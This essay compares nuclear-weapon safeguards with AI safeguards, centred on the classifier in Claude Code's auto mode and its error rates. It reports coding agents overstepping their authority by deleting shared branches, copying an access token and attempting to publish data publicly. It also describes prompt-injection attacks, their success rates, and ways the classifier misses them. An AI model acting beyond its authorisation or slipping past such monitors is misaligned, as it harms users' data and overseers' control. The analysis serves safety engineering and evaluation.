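# Balancing usability and assured safeguards in high-stakes AI: lessons from nuclear weapons

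## The always/never problem in nuclear weapons and in AI

The always/never problem is a conflict between two demands on a dangerous machine: it must work every time its rightful authority orders it to, and it must do no harm at any other time. The name comes from the control of nuclear weapons in the United States. Under the rule set out in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. Engineers and officers try to meet both demands with safeguards, which are technical or procedural measures that limit what a system does or who may use it. But a safeguard that helps meet one demand can make the other harder to meet.

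Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem. Programmers give AI systems access to working computers, security teams use AI systems against intruders, and armed forces use automated systems to sort warnings. The always requirement is that the system does its authorised job when people need it, and the never requirement is that it does not cause a stated harm by accident, by error or without authority. Both requirements affect the operator, the person or organisation that uses the system and has to work under its safeguards.

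### Surety, safety and reliability

Surety is the US term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term, and divides it into three parts. Safety measures minimise the chance of a nuclear detonation through accident, error, unauthorised action or an act of nature. Security protects the weapon against theft, sabotage, damage and unauthorised access, with guards, barriers, sensors and staff screening. Use control differs from the other two because it must both block deliberate unauthorised use and allow authorised use. Its best-known device is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code.

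Reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as its designers and the military intended. In the Department's account, reliability concerns what must work, while safety concerns how things fail. In "normal" environments, which run from storage through to wartime use, a weapon must be both safe and reliable. In "abnormal" environments, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire, it must stay safe but need not remain fully reliable. A warhead that is destroyed by fire without a nuclear detonation has therefore met its safety requirement.

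A locked medicine cabinet on a hospital ward poses the same conflict. The lock keeps the drugs from thieves, but it also keeps them from a nurse who can't find the key. Suppose the lock opens for the nurse 99 times in 100 and a thief can beat it one time in ten. A second lock of the same kind, with independent faults, cuts the thief's chance to one in 100, but the nurse then gets in only about 98 times in 100. Whether the second lock is worth adding depends on what is in the cabinet and how quickly a patient might need it. Spare keys have the opposite effect, since more nurses can get in but more keys go missing. It also matters how the lock breaks, because one that jams shut keeps the drugs secure but out of reach of the patient who needs them.

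Weapon designers also face this kind of trade-off. Some high explosives are so insensitive to shock and heat that an accident is very unlikely to set them off, but they are heavier and bulkier than conventional ones and don't fit in some weapons. Some US warheads lack some of the available safety features, which the Department attributes to performance trade-offs.

Deterrence makes the always requirement especially important for nuclear weapons. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that if an enemy believed a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis (Feaver, 2017, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*). He distinguished a system that fails safe from one that will "fail impotent", with no usable weapon when the president needs one. On this reasoning, a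 safeguard that casts doubt on whether the arsenal will work can raise the risk of nuclear war, which the never requirement exists to prevent.

### Who holds the means of use

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) is the standard academic treatment of the dilemma. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Governing the Bomb* (2018) draws on it to set out what each side requires. "Always" requires forces that can survive an attack, weapons that work and strong communications. "Never" requires preventing both accidental and unauthorised use, which are different problems. Arceneaux (2015) explains in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that accidental use comes from causes such as sloppy handling or faulty design. Unauthorised use happens when military personnel decide to fire without an order, perhaps because a faction has its own aims or a field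 commander sees no other way to avoid defeat. Better wiring may prevent accidental use, but it does not stop a commander who has both the means and a motive to fire.

Feaver's book also distinguished two ways of allotting those means. Under assertive control, the top authority keeps the means of use until it releases them to operators. This favours the never requirement, but it slows the response and leaves operators unable to act if the leadership dies or loses contact. Under delegative control, operators already hold the means, which favours the always requirement but relies on them to behave as they should.

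The United States has tried several arrangements. According to SIPRI, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission at first kept physical possession of the weapons, and the military would receive them only on a civilian decision. As the arsenal grew, this became cumbersome, and also dangerous because it slowed any response. Custody passed to the military in the late 1940s and early 1950s, though the president kept the legal authority to order a nuclear strike. PALs offered a way for the military to hold weapons without being able to fire them. They also raised the new question of who should have the codes and how the codes would reach the crews in a crisis.

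In the other direction, Eisenhower authorised the armed forces in 1957 to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances when there was no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that the commander must then hold everything needed to give a launch order that looks genuine to everyone further down the chain. A lock that required a code from Washington would therefore defeat the purpose.

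Arceneaux treats assertive and delegative control as the ends of a spectrum, and few real systems sit at either extreme. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), the nuclear strategy scholar Vipin Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to fire at some point, so the useful question is when. The labels "assertive" and "delegative" describe arrangements better than they predict them. Feaver had expected firm civilian control of the military to accompany delegation in new nuclear states, but when Arceneaux checked this against India and Pakistan, he found the opposite.

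### From nuclear weapons to autonomous systems

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, applied the always/never dilemma to autonomous systems, which perform tasks on their own with or without human supervision. Airlines and the nuclear power industry put safety first, but a military has to balance safety against effectiveness against an enemy. Automation can help meet the always requirement by speeding up warnings and carrying orders through damaged communications, but it threatens the never requirement because it copes badly with situations its designers did not foresee. They cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who judged that meeting both requirements is effectively "impossible".

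If governments have to compromise on either "always" or "never", they will differ over which. Horowitz and colleagues expect the choice to depend on how secure a government feels. A government that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike may accept the risks of new automation, while one that trusts its forces to survive has little reason to. They point to Perimeter, a reported Soviet system that would check for nuclear explosions and for contact with the military command, and could help launch a counterattack if the leadership was dead. Accounts of how it worked differ.

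Horowitz and colleagues also describe two opposite mistakes that people make with machines: a trust gap, in which they refuse to rely on a system that outperforms them, and automation bias, in which they defer to a system that is wrong. The first is an always failure because it leaves a useful tool idle, while the second can allow a prohibited harm. The whole comparison calls for caution because they wrote mostly about older automation, which follows hand-written if-then rules, and thought machine learning too immature for nuclear operations. Today's AI models learn their behaviour from data, so an engineer cannot predict what the system will do just by reading its rules.

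An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to pursue a goal through a series of actions such as searching files, running commands and calling other programs. A permission prompt stops the agent before an action so that a person can decide whether to approve it. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. When used as a safeguard, it checks each action an agent proposes and allows or blocks it.

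### Three AI cases

The same pair of requirements looks different in different jobs.

| System | Always requirement | Never requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Finish the task its user set, including steps that change real files and services | Destroy data, leak it or alter shared systems without the user's authority |
| Model used by cyber defenders | Help an authorised defender find flaws, study hostile code and respond during an attack | Give an attacker a working way in, or act against systems the defender has no right to touch |
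| Military decision aid | Give a commander a usable assessment in time to act, even with damaged communications | Cause an attack on friendly forces or civilians, or one that no authorised person chose |

The coding agent is the best documented of the three. Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent has deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes each incident to the model taking initiative that its user had not intended. All three involved powers that a coding agent needs for legitimate work, so an agent that could never delete a branch or access a database would be safer but much less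 useful.

Users of Claude Code can choose how much to delegate. With permission prompts on, the developer has something close to assertive control and approves the agent's actions one at a time. Users can also turn off every check, which lets the agent use all its powers without approval. A sandbox limits the powers themselves by confining the agent to an isolated space where it can do little damage, but it has to be set up for each new capability, and any task that requires the network breaks the isolation. The newest option, "auto mode", replaces the human approver with a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of the company's subscription plans would start in this mode from August. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

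This adds a link that the nuclear chain of command did not have. The developer directs the agent and reports to the employer, so a company may believe it tightly controls its systems while its developers have handed that control to the software.

The main difficulty in helping cyber defenders is telling them apart from intruders. A defender may need code that exploits a flaw to confirm that the flaw is real, and an intruder wants the same code. The speed of attacks makes this harder. Feaver and Geers argued that because a network attack can come fast and by surprise, and only trained specialists can answer it, defenders may need some authority in advance, much as Eisenhower's commanders did. They also saw a limit to the parallel, since the American military has prepared for nuclear war since 1945 without fighting one, whereas American networks are under some form of attack nearly all the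 time and the country tolerates a great deal of minor damage. A rule of "no harm, ever" is sensible for a warhead, but a cyber defender needs a narrower never requirement that names the harms nobody will accept.

A military decision aid collects data, classifies what it detects and may recommend a response, while a person makes the decision. This arrangement is sometimes a safeguard, but requiring human approval for every attack does not satisfy the never requirement unless the person is in a position to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles with the highest confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting their automated radar systems,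 which were wrong. Horowitz and colleagues stress that people had the final say over firing in both shootdowns.

### Three views of the conflict

People who accept both requirements still disagree about which should give way. One view puts safeguards first wherever the harm is irreversible. A task can usually wait until tomorrow, but nobody can take back a detonation or unpublish a company's secrets. Nuclear practice gives this view some support. The Department of Defense lets designers trade away particular safety features, but every US warhead must meet a fixed set of numerical safety criteria. Anthropic's classifier has similar rules, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. But inaction can also cause irreversible harm. While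 a defender waits an hour for approval, an intruder may wipe the servers.

Others reply that a safeguard which stops the mission is itself a danger. The strongest case is the argument from deterrence, but it does not transfer easily to AI, since a stalled coding agent usually delays someone by an afternoon and does not tempt an enemy to attack. The "paradox of control" that Feaver described to the senators applies more readily: the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even to the point where the subordinates cannot do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to work around the safeguards, in ways their superiors may not know of or fully understand. Claude Code's permission prompts led to the same problem. Users faced so many that some stopped paying close attention to what they approved, and others could turn the prompts off altogether. Still, anyone who finds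 a safeguard tiresome can say that it endangers the mission, so the claim needs evidence each time.

The third view is that good design removes much of the conflict. The best example is the stronglink, a mechanism inside a warhead that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators until it receives a specific signal. In Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, a manager at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, compares it to a vault door. The authorised sequence can produce the signal, but lightning or a short circuit cannot. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) goes further and recommends designing the safety and reliability functions to fail from different causes. A small part in the stronglink may then break and leave the weapon useless, but the shutter will still block stray electricity. Feaver also credits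 earlier leaders with improving nuclear command and control without making the dilemma worse.

Some evidence from AI also supports this third view. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than people did when answering permission prompts, and it interrupted the work less. But design seldom removes the conflict. Anthropic's classifier first runs a quick check that blocks freely, then a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flagged. Anthropic writes that the split "breaks this trade-off", meaning the one between careful judgement and the amount of computing required. The trade-off between always and never remains, because the second stage removes most of the false blocks (legitimate actions that the safeguard stopped) but also lets a few more dangerous actions through. Stronglinks have drawbacks too, since every added part can fail, and the electrical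 version has about 250 pieces.

The classifier also has a harder kind of task, because it has to interpret what a user means. A stronglink only has to distinguish one pattern of pulses from anything an accident might produce. When a user types "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier has to determine whether the user has authorized the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

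## Writing both requirements down as numbers

Tests can show only that an event is rarer than some rate under specified conditions, not that it will never happen, so anyone who wants to check a never requirement must first put a number on it. The always requirement also needs a number, which for a nuclear weapon is its reliability. The never requirement took longer to quantify, and the early attempts went wrong in ways that an AI developer could easily repeat.

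### The American limits

The Department of Defense holds every US warhead to three limits. In normal environments, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply before the weapon has received the signals that enable it. The third limit, called one-point safety, applies when the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash. The chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must then not exceed one in a million.

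Engineers can work with these limits because the terms have exact meanings. Each weapon's documents describe its path from storage to target and define the environments it will encounter on the way. Normal environments might include temperatures from -180°F to 155°F, the 10G jolt of a missile launch, and a two-inch drop inside a container.

Under these definitions, none of the three limits covers contamination spread by a bomb's conventional explosive. The Department counts an explosion as nuclear only if it releases more nuclear energy than the energy of four pounds of TNT. In 1966 an American bomber collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. The Sandia engineer Jason Weaver records in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the United States took away about 1,400 tons of contaminated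 soil and vegetation.

### How Walske set the figures

An early attempt, a 1955 Army study that Martin Hellman reconstructs in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, based its figures on American floods, earthquakes and tornadoes over the previous 50 years. It proposed that the country could tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as natural disasters of similar size. This gave a chance of one in 100,000 a year for the largest hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for small atomic bombs. A follow-up report in 1957 doubted the analogy, since people regard an earthquake as unavoidable but would blame the military for a nuclear accident. Hellman also found that the arithmetic made little sense. He put deaths from natural disasters at roughly 500 a year, which a one in 100,000 chance would match only if a single explosion killed 50 million people, about a third of the population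 at the time.

By the late 1960s, a typical requirement limited the chance of an accidental detonation to one in a million but did not say what the figure applied to. William Stevens, a retired Sandia engineer, explains in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) why this worried Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy. If the limit applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 of them, the chance of an accidental detonation somewhere in the stockpile was one in 100. No official could have defended that figure in public. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for a weapon already in an accident.

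In a letter of 14 March 1968, Walske kept the limit of one in a million per accident and set a separate limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime for everyday conditions. For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, the second limit amounts to one in 100,000. He also allowed a looser limit of one in 10,000 for a warhead that had been launched but had not yet received its final arming signal. According to Weaver, the letter also cleared up confusion about how to calculate the risk. Some agencies had calculated the chance of a detonation given an accident, while others had multiplied that by the chance of the accident itself, which made the same weapon look much safer.

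The one-point rule had a similar loophole. Stevens describes a design whose explosive had about a one in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear yield if it went off at one particular spot. The chance of an accident setting it off there was perhaps one in 1,000, so the combined chance came to one in a million and the design appeared to pass. In April 1968 the Pentagon reworded the rule to cover a detonation starting at "any one point", so designers could no longer count on an accident missing the weak spot.

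When Walske set the new limits in a letter, he believed, too optimistically, that they would not add to the time or cost of developing weapons. Sandia's safety engineers soon found that switches and circuit boards behaved unpredictably in fires. They developed a safety design in response, but according to Weaver, only half the stockpile had it in 1990. Engineers may need decades to show that their equipment meets such limits.

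### Writing the same kind of rule for an AI system

To do the same for a coding agent, a developer has to specify which harms must not happen, which authorised tasks must succeed, which conditions the requirement covers and how to count exposure.

The definition of a harm needs a threshold, as the definition of a nuclear detonation does. Anthropic graded the severity of coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A never requirement could use both scales to forbid any action of severity 7 or above that the user had not asked for. A model did the grading, though, so its mistakes would carry over into any count of violations.

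The list of tasks keeps the developer honest about the always requirement. Without it, an agent that refuses every request would pass.

Normal conditions should include small, everyday faults. At Anthropic, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, an agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. The main abnormal condition is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads. "Resistant to prompt injection" would be a poor requirement unless it named the setting, because the results can depend heavily on where the agent is working. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts when it was writing code, but that 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt when it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards.

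Here is how such a requirement might look for a coding agent, with invented limits.

| | Ordinary work | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that must not happen | Deleting live customer data without the user's request | Sending passwords or source code to an outsider |
| Task that must succeed | Finishing the jobs on an agreed list | Finishing the user's job, or stopping and reporting the attack |
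| Conditions covered | Vague instructions, failed uploads, full disks | Hostile instructions in web pages, files and emails |
| Unit of exposure | Each action | Each attack attempt |
| Never limit | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always limit | 98% of jobs | 90% of jobs |

Agents take so many actions that even ordinary work may need a limit as strict as one harmful event per billion actions. Suppose a developer accepts one per million, and its customers' agents take ten million actions a day in total. That allows ten harmful events a day, or about 3,650 a year. The table's limit of one in a billion would still allow one every 100 days.

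The same risk also looks different depending on the unit and who is counting. If a typical session has 200 actions, a risk of one in a million per action is one in 5,000 per session. A small firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would expect an incident about every 100 days and might conclude after a quiet month that the agent was safe, even though the developer would still see ten incidents a day.

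Walske distinguished the chance of an accident from the chance of a detonation given an accident, and the same distinction is useful here. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in 100,000 actions and a classifier stops nine out of ten attempts. One action in a million is then a dangerous one that gets through, which meets the limit. If a new model attempts dangerous actions ten times as often, the harm rises tenfold even though the classifier still stops nine out of ten. A developer should therefore set one limit on the fraction of dangerous attempts the classifier misses and another on the fraction of all actions that are dangerous and get through.

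### What a clean test can prove

Suppose each trial has a probability p of failure. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, and is lower still at higher failure rates. So a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To show a failure rate of at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. The always requirement takes far fewer trials to check, since 300 without a failure are enough to show that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time. A team with a limited testing budget can therefore have good evidence that its product works but almost none that it is safe.

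Nuclear weapons engineers could not get close to three million trials. Thirty accidents without a nuclear detonation would show only that the detonation rate was below about one in ten per accident. The accidents of the early 1950s did not count as trials because, as Weaver points out, crews kept the nuclear material separate from the weapon until shortly before use.

AI developers can run many more tests, but showing that failures are very rare is still difficult. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested Claude Code against 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each one ten times. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If all 720 trials were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate for each model would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But a model that resists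 an attack once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The right bound probably lies between the two, and both are far above one in a million.

VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached that level after about eight attempts. The actual rate was no higher after 200, presumably because attacks succeeded early on some targets and kept failing on others.

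The Trajectory Labs result has some weight, because the same attacks worked against another model. They succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran with full access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on. However, Anthropic's latest models let through only 0.09% of the attacks with auto mode's checks turned off, or about two in 2,160 attempts if three models faced 720 each. With so few attacks left to stop, the test could show little about what auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could tune them against the model in use.

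More basically, the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Later that summer Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. This is consistent with a bound of 0.4% or 4%, because Rehberger's attack was not drawn from the same set as the test attacks. An attacker has no reason to choose attacks at random and will use the one that works. Willison had made the same point in June about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. The 3/n rule gives a bound of one in 2,000 for that assistant, but Willison (2026) still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

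Records from live use can help measure how often harmful actions occur under ordinary conditions. At ten million actions a day, a developer collects records of three million actions in about seven hours. But the count is useful only if somebody notices every harmful action, and nobody may notice a deleted file for months. The count also has to restart with each new model or classifier. Nuclear warheads stay in service for decades, while OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer before Anthropic published the comparison.

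When a required failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, a developer has to argue from the design that the system meets it. Weapons engineers do this by multiplying probabilities, as with the two locks on the medicine cabinet. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 times, the chance of both failing is one in a million, and each system needs only about 3,000 trials without a failure. Weaver warns that this works only if the failures are independent. When a B-52 broke apart over North Carolina in 1961, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs.

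An agent and the classifier that checks it are both AI models, so one misleading file might fool both. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 attacks. Multiplying those rates gives a combined failure rate of one in a million, but if one attack in 10,000 beats both, the actual rate is about a hundred times higher. A safer design pairs the classifier with a measure that does not depend on understanding text. Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that cannot reach any passwords cannot leak them, however an attacker words the request, and an engineer can confirm this by checking the agent's access.

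### Who should set the limit

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to agree on a numerical limit for the risk of an accidental nuclear launch where AI is used in nuclear command. They suggest keeping that risk below one in ten million a year, whatever mix of AI and older equipment a country uses. They argue that promising to keep a person in control is not enough, because a person can act on false information from a machine. Their precedent is civil nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and it later gave operators more freedom in how to meet its safety goals.

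Saltini and Pan would check the limit with an event tree, a diagram that starts with one fault and follows each way it could develop. Suppose an AI system reports a non-existent attack once a year. Other sensors fail to correct the report one time in 1,000, the officers who check the data miss the error one time in 1,000, and leaders order a launch on one in ten of the reports that get through. Multiplying these invented figures gives a chance of one in ten million a year. But nobody has measured how often officers miss such an error in a real crisis, and multiplying them also assumes that whatever fooled the sensors will not also fool the officers. The historical record cannot supply the missing evidence, because eighty years without an accidental launch shows only that the rate is below about 4% a year, even if nothing had changed in that time.

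Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. This is a good argument for drawing the tree, since planners then have to list what has to go wrong, but it gives weaker support for calculating a final figure. That figure could give false comfort to a government that wanted to install the system anyway.

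Khlaaf and West (2025) worry about who chooses the figure. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies, citing a race with China, are replacing established risk thresholds with looser ones of their own. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide how much to accept. They also argue that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should not substitute for showing that a system is safe for a particular use.

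Khlaaf and West reproduce the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems as an example of an established threshold. The lowest level allows a system to fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. Judged by failure rate alone, the 4% bound from the Trajectory Labs test would put auto mode in the lowest level, and the 0.4% bound would put it one level higher. Neither level would normally be enough for a system that many lives depend on.

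Khlaaf and West are less convincing on the history. They write that Americans have largely set such thresholds through broad democratic deliberation. That may describe civil nuclear power, but one official, Walske, set the warhead limits after consulting a handful of Sandia engineers and picking a figure he thought the country could accept. The limits have still lasted for more than half a century. Walske had some distance from the people who had to meet them, which an AI company judging its own product lacks.

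Anthropic's stated test for auto mode was whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a threshold for safety-critical systems because, they argue, AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison with people is still the right one for a developer whose options are auto mode and permission prompts. But a hospital or an air force cannot use it to determine whether either option is safe enough.

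## Measuring what a safeguard costs in lost work

The US Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile carried the W47 warhead, which had a safety device that left some of the warheads unable to explode. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) give the history in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. The designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had not made the warhead's basic design one-point safe when the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958, and they could not develop a better design without tests. Instead, they added a mechanical safing device to prevent a nuclear yield if the conventional explosive went off by accident. Such devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers were confident in this one.

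The warheads then corroded, and in a large number of those that engineers sampled, the mechanism would not finish arming the weapon. Miller and colleagues give no percentage but conclude that a large fraction of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. The laboratory found no workable repair, so it replaced the primary, the first of a hydrogen bomb's two stages, with a design it knew to be one-point safe. It needed a nuclear test to certify the result.

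The three authors worked at Livermore, which had designed the W47, and were urging Congress not to restrict nuclear testing. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, which took the other side of that debate, argues that the W47 was not adequately tested before it entered the stockpile. On either account, a safeguard that served the never requirement had badly undermined the always requirement.

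Military requirements for warheads rank nuclear safety first and operational reliability fourth, according to Miller and colleagues. Where two requirements conflict, designers protect the higher one and try to limit the harm to the lower. The ranking does not show how much a safety device will reduce reliability. Someone has to measure that, and keep measuring it, because a device can get worse in service, as the W47's did.

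### Six costs to count

A safeguard on an AI system can take away useful work in at least six ways.

| Cost | What to count |
|---|---|
| False blocks | Legitimate actions stopped, as a share of all legitimate actions |
| Delay | Waiting time added to each action, including those that pass |
| Staff time | Minutes people spend approving actions, appealing blocks and redoing work |
| Computing cost | Extra processing for every check and every retry |
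| Upkeep | Hours spent writing rules, updating them and repairing the safeguard |
| Lost capability | Jobs that operators give up, or do with a weaker tool |

The six overlap, so a team that adds them together can easily count the same lost hour twice. For example, a false block often causes a delay that uses up staff time.

A safeguard can require little extra computing. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier adds little processing to each action, and in August 2026 the company stopped charging users on several subscription plans for it. Short delays can matter more, because they add up. If each check took three seconds, a task with 100 checks would take five minutes longer. Nobody would notice that delay in a job left to run overnight, but someone defending against an attack might.

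Upkeep is easy to underestimate because it continues after the safeguard is in place. By default, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in. A company that wants its agents to use company storage and internal services has to list them and keep the list current. If nobody does, the classifier may treat a company server as an outside destination and block a routine upload.

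Comparing how much people finish with and without a safeguard can capture several kinds of lost work at once. Anthropic reports that among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (PRs) than other users. This suggests roughly how much work the older permission prompts were holding up. But the most active developers may also be the first to adopt a new mode, and a count of pull requests does not measure their quality. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. A company could get a better estimate by assigning the mode to its developers at random.

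### How Anthropic's two-stage classifier works

Anthropic's March 2026 description of auto mode gave an unusually full account of the safeguard's errors, with figures for both the harmless actions that the classifier blocked and the dangerous ones it missed.

The agent can read and search files without the classifier checking, because neither action changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review those edits later in version control, the software that records changes to code. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the folder.

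For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

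The classifier has two stages. The first is a quick check that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower review reasons step by step from the same input and can overturn the block. Because the slower review never examines actions that the quick check let through, it can remove false blocks but cannot catch dangerous actions that the quick check missed. It adds to the misses whenever it mistakenly allows a dangerous action that the quick check had flagged.

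Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorised. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

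These figures also show that the slower review released about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick check had flagged, and about 11% of the dangerous ones. Adding the slower review raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, where the violation was usually clearer.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat one earlier approval as permission for every similar action, or read a vague request as covering a drastic step. This probably explains why more reasoning can lead to more misses. To clear a legitimate action, the slower review has to look for evidence that the user agreed to it, and sometimes it accepts evidence that is too weak. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits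 outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic accepted the extra misses because it wanted auto mode to replace running the agent with no checks, and users would have little reason to switch if it kept interrupting them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the program shuts down.

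With the quick check alone, which has a false-block rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would be blocked 20 times in about 235 actions. With the full pipeline, where the rate is 0.4%, reaching 20 blocks would take about 5,000 actions. The quick check alone would therefore halt many long jobs that would finish under the full pipeline.

Both sets of test data have limits. The 17% miss rate is only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that went unnoticed, because all 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The 0.4% rate of false blocks comes from the work of Anthropic's own staff, so a hospital's programmers, with different systems and habits, could see more or fewer.

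### What the error rates mean in use

Even a false-block rate of 0.4% matters when an agent takes many actions. If each harmless action has a chance f of being blocked, the chance of at least one false block in n actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Over 100 actions, that chance is about 33% for the full pipeline and 99.99% for the quick check alone, which averages eight or nine false blocks per run.

The formula assumes that false blocks are independent, which they rarely are. An agent that needs a certain command to finish its job may try it several times and be blocked each time. False blocks would then be concentrated in a few sessions. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. Independent false blocks at a rate of 0.4% would produce that share if a typical session had about 26 checked actions.

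Anthropic presents Gusto's 10% as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". A count of denials cannot show that, because it mixes correct blocks with false ones. The proportion of each depends heavily on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are then dangerous and 99,900 are harmless, and Anthropic's error rates give these results:

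| Per 100,000 actions | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.1% | 17% |

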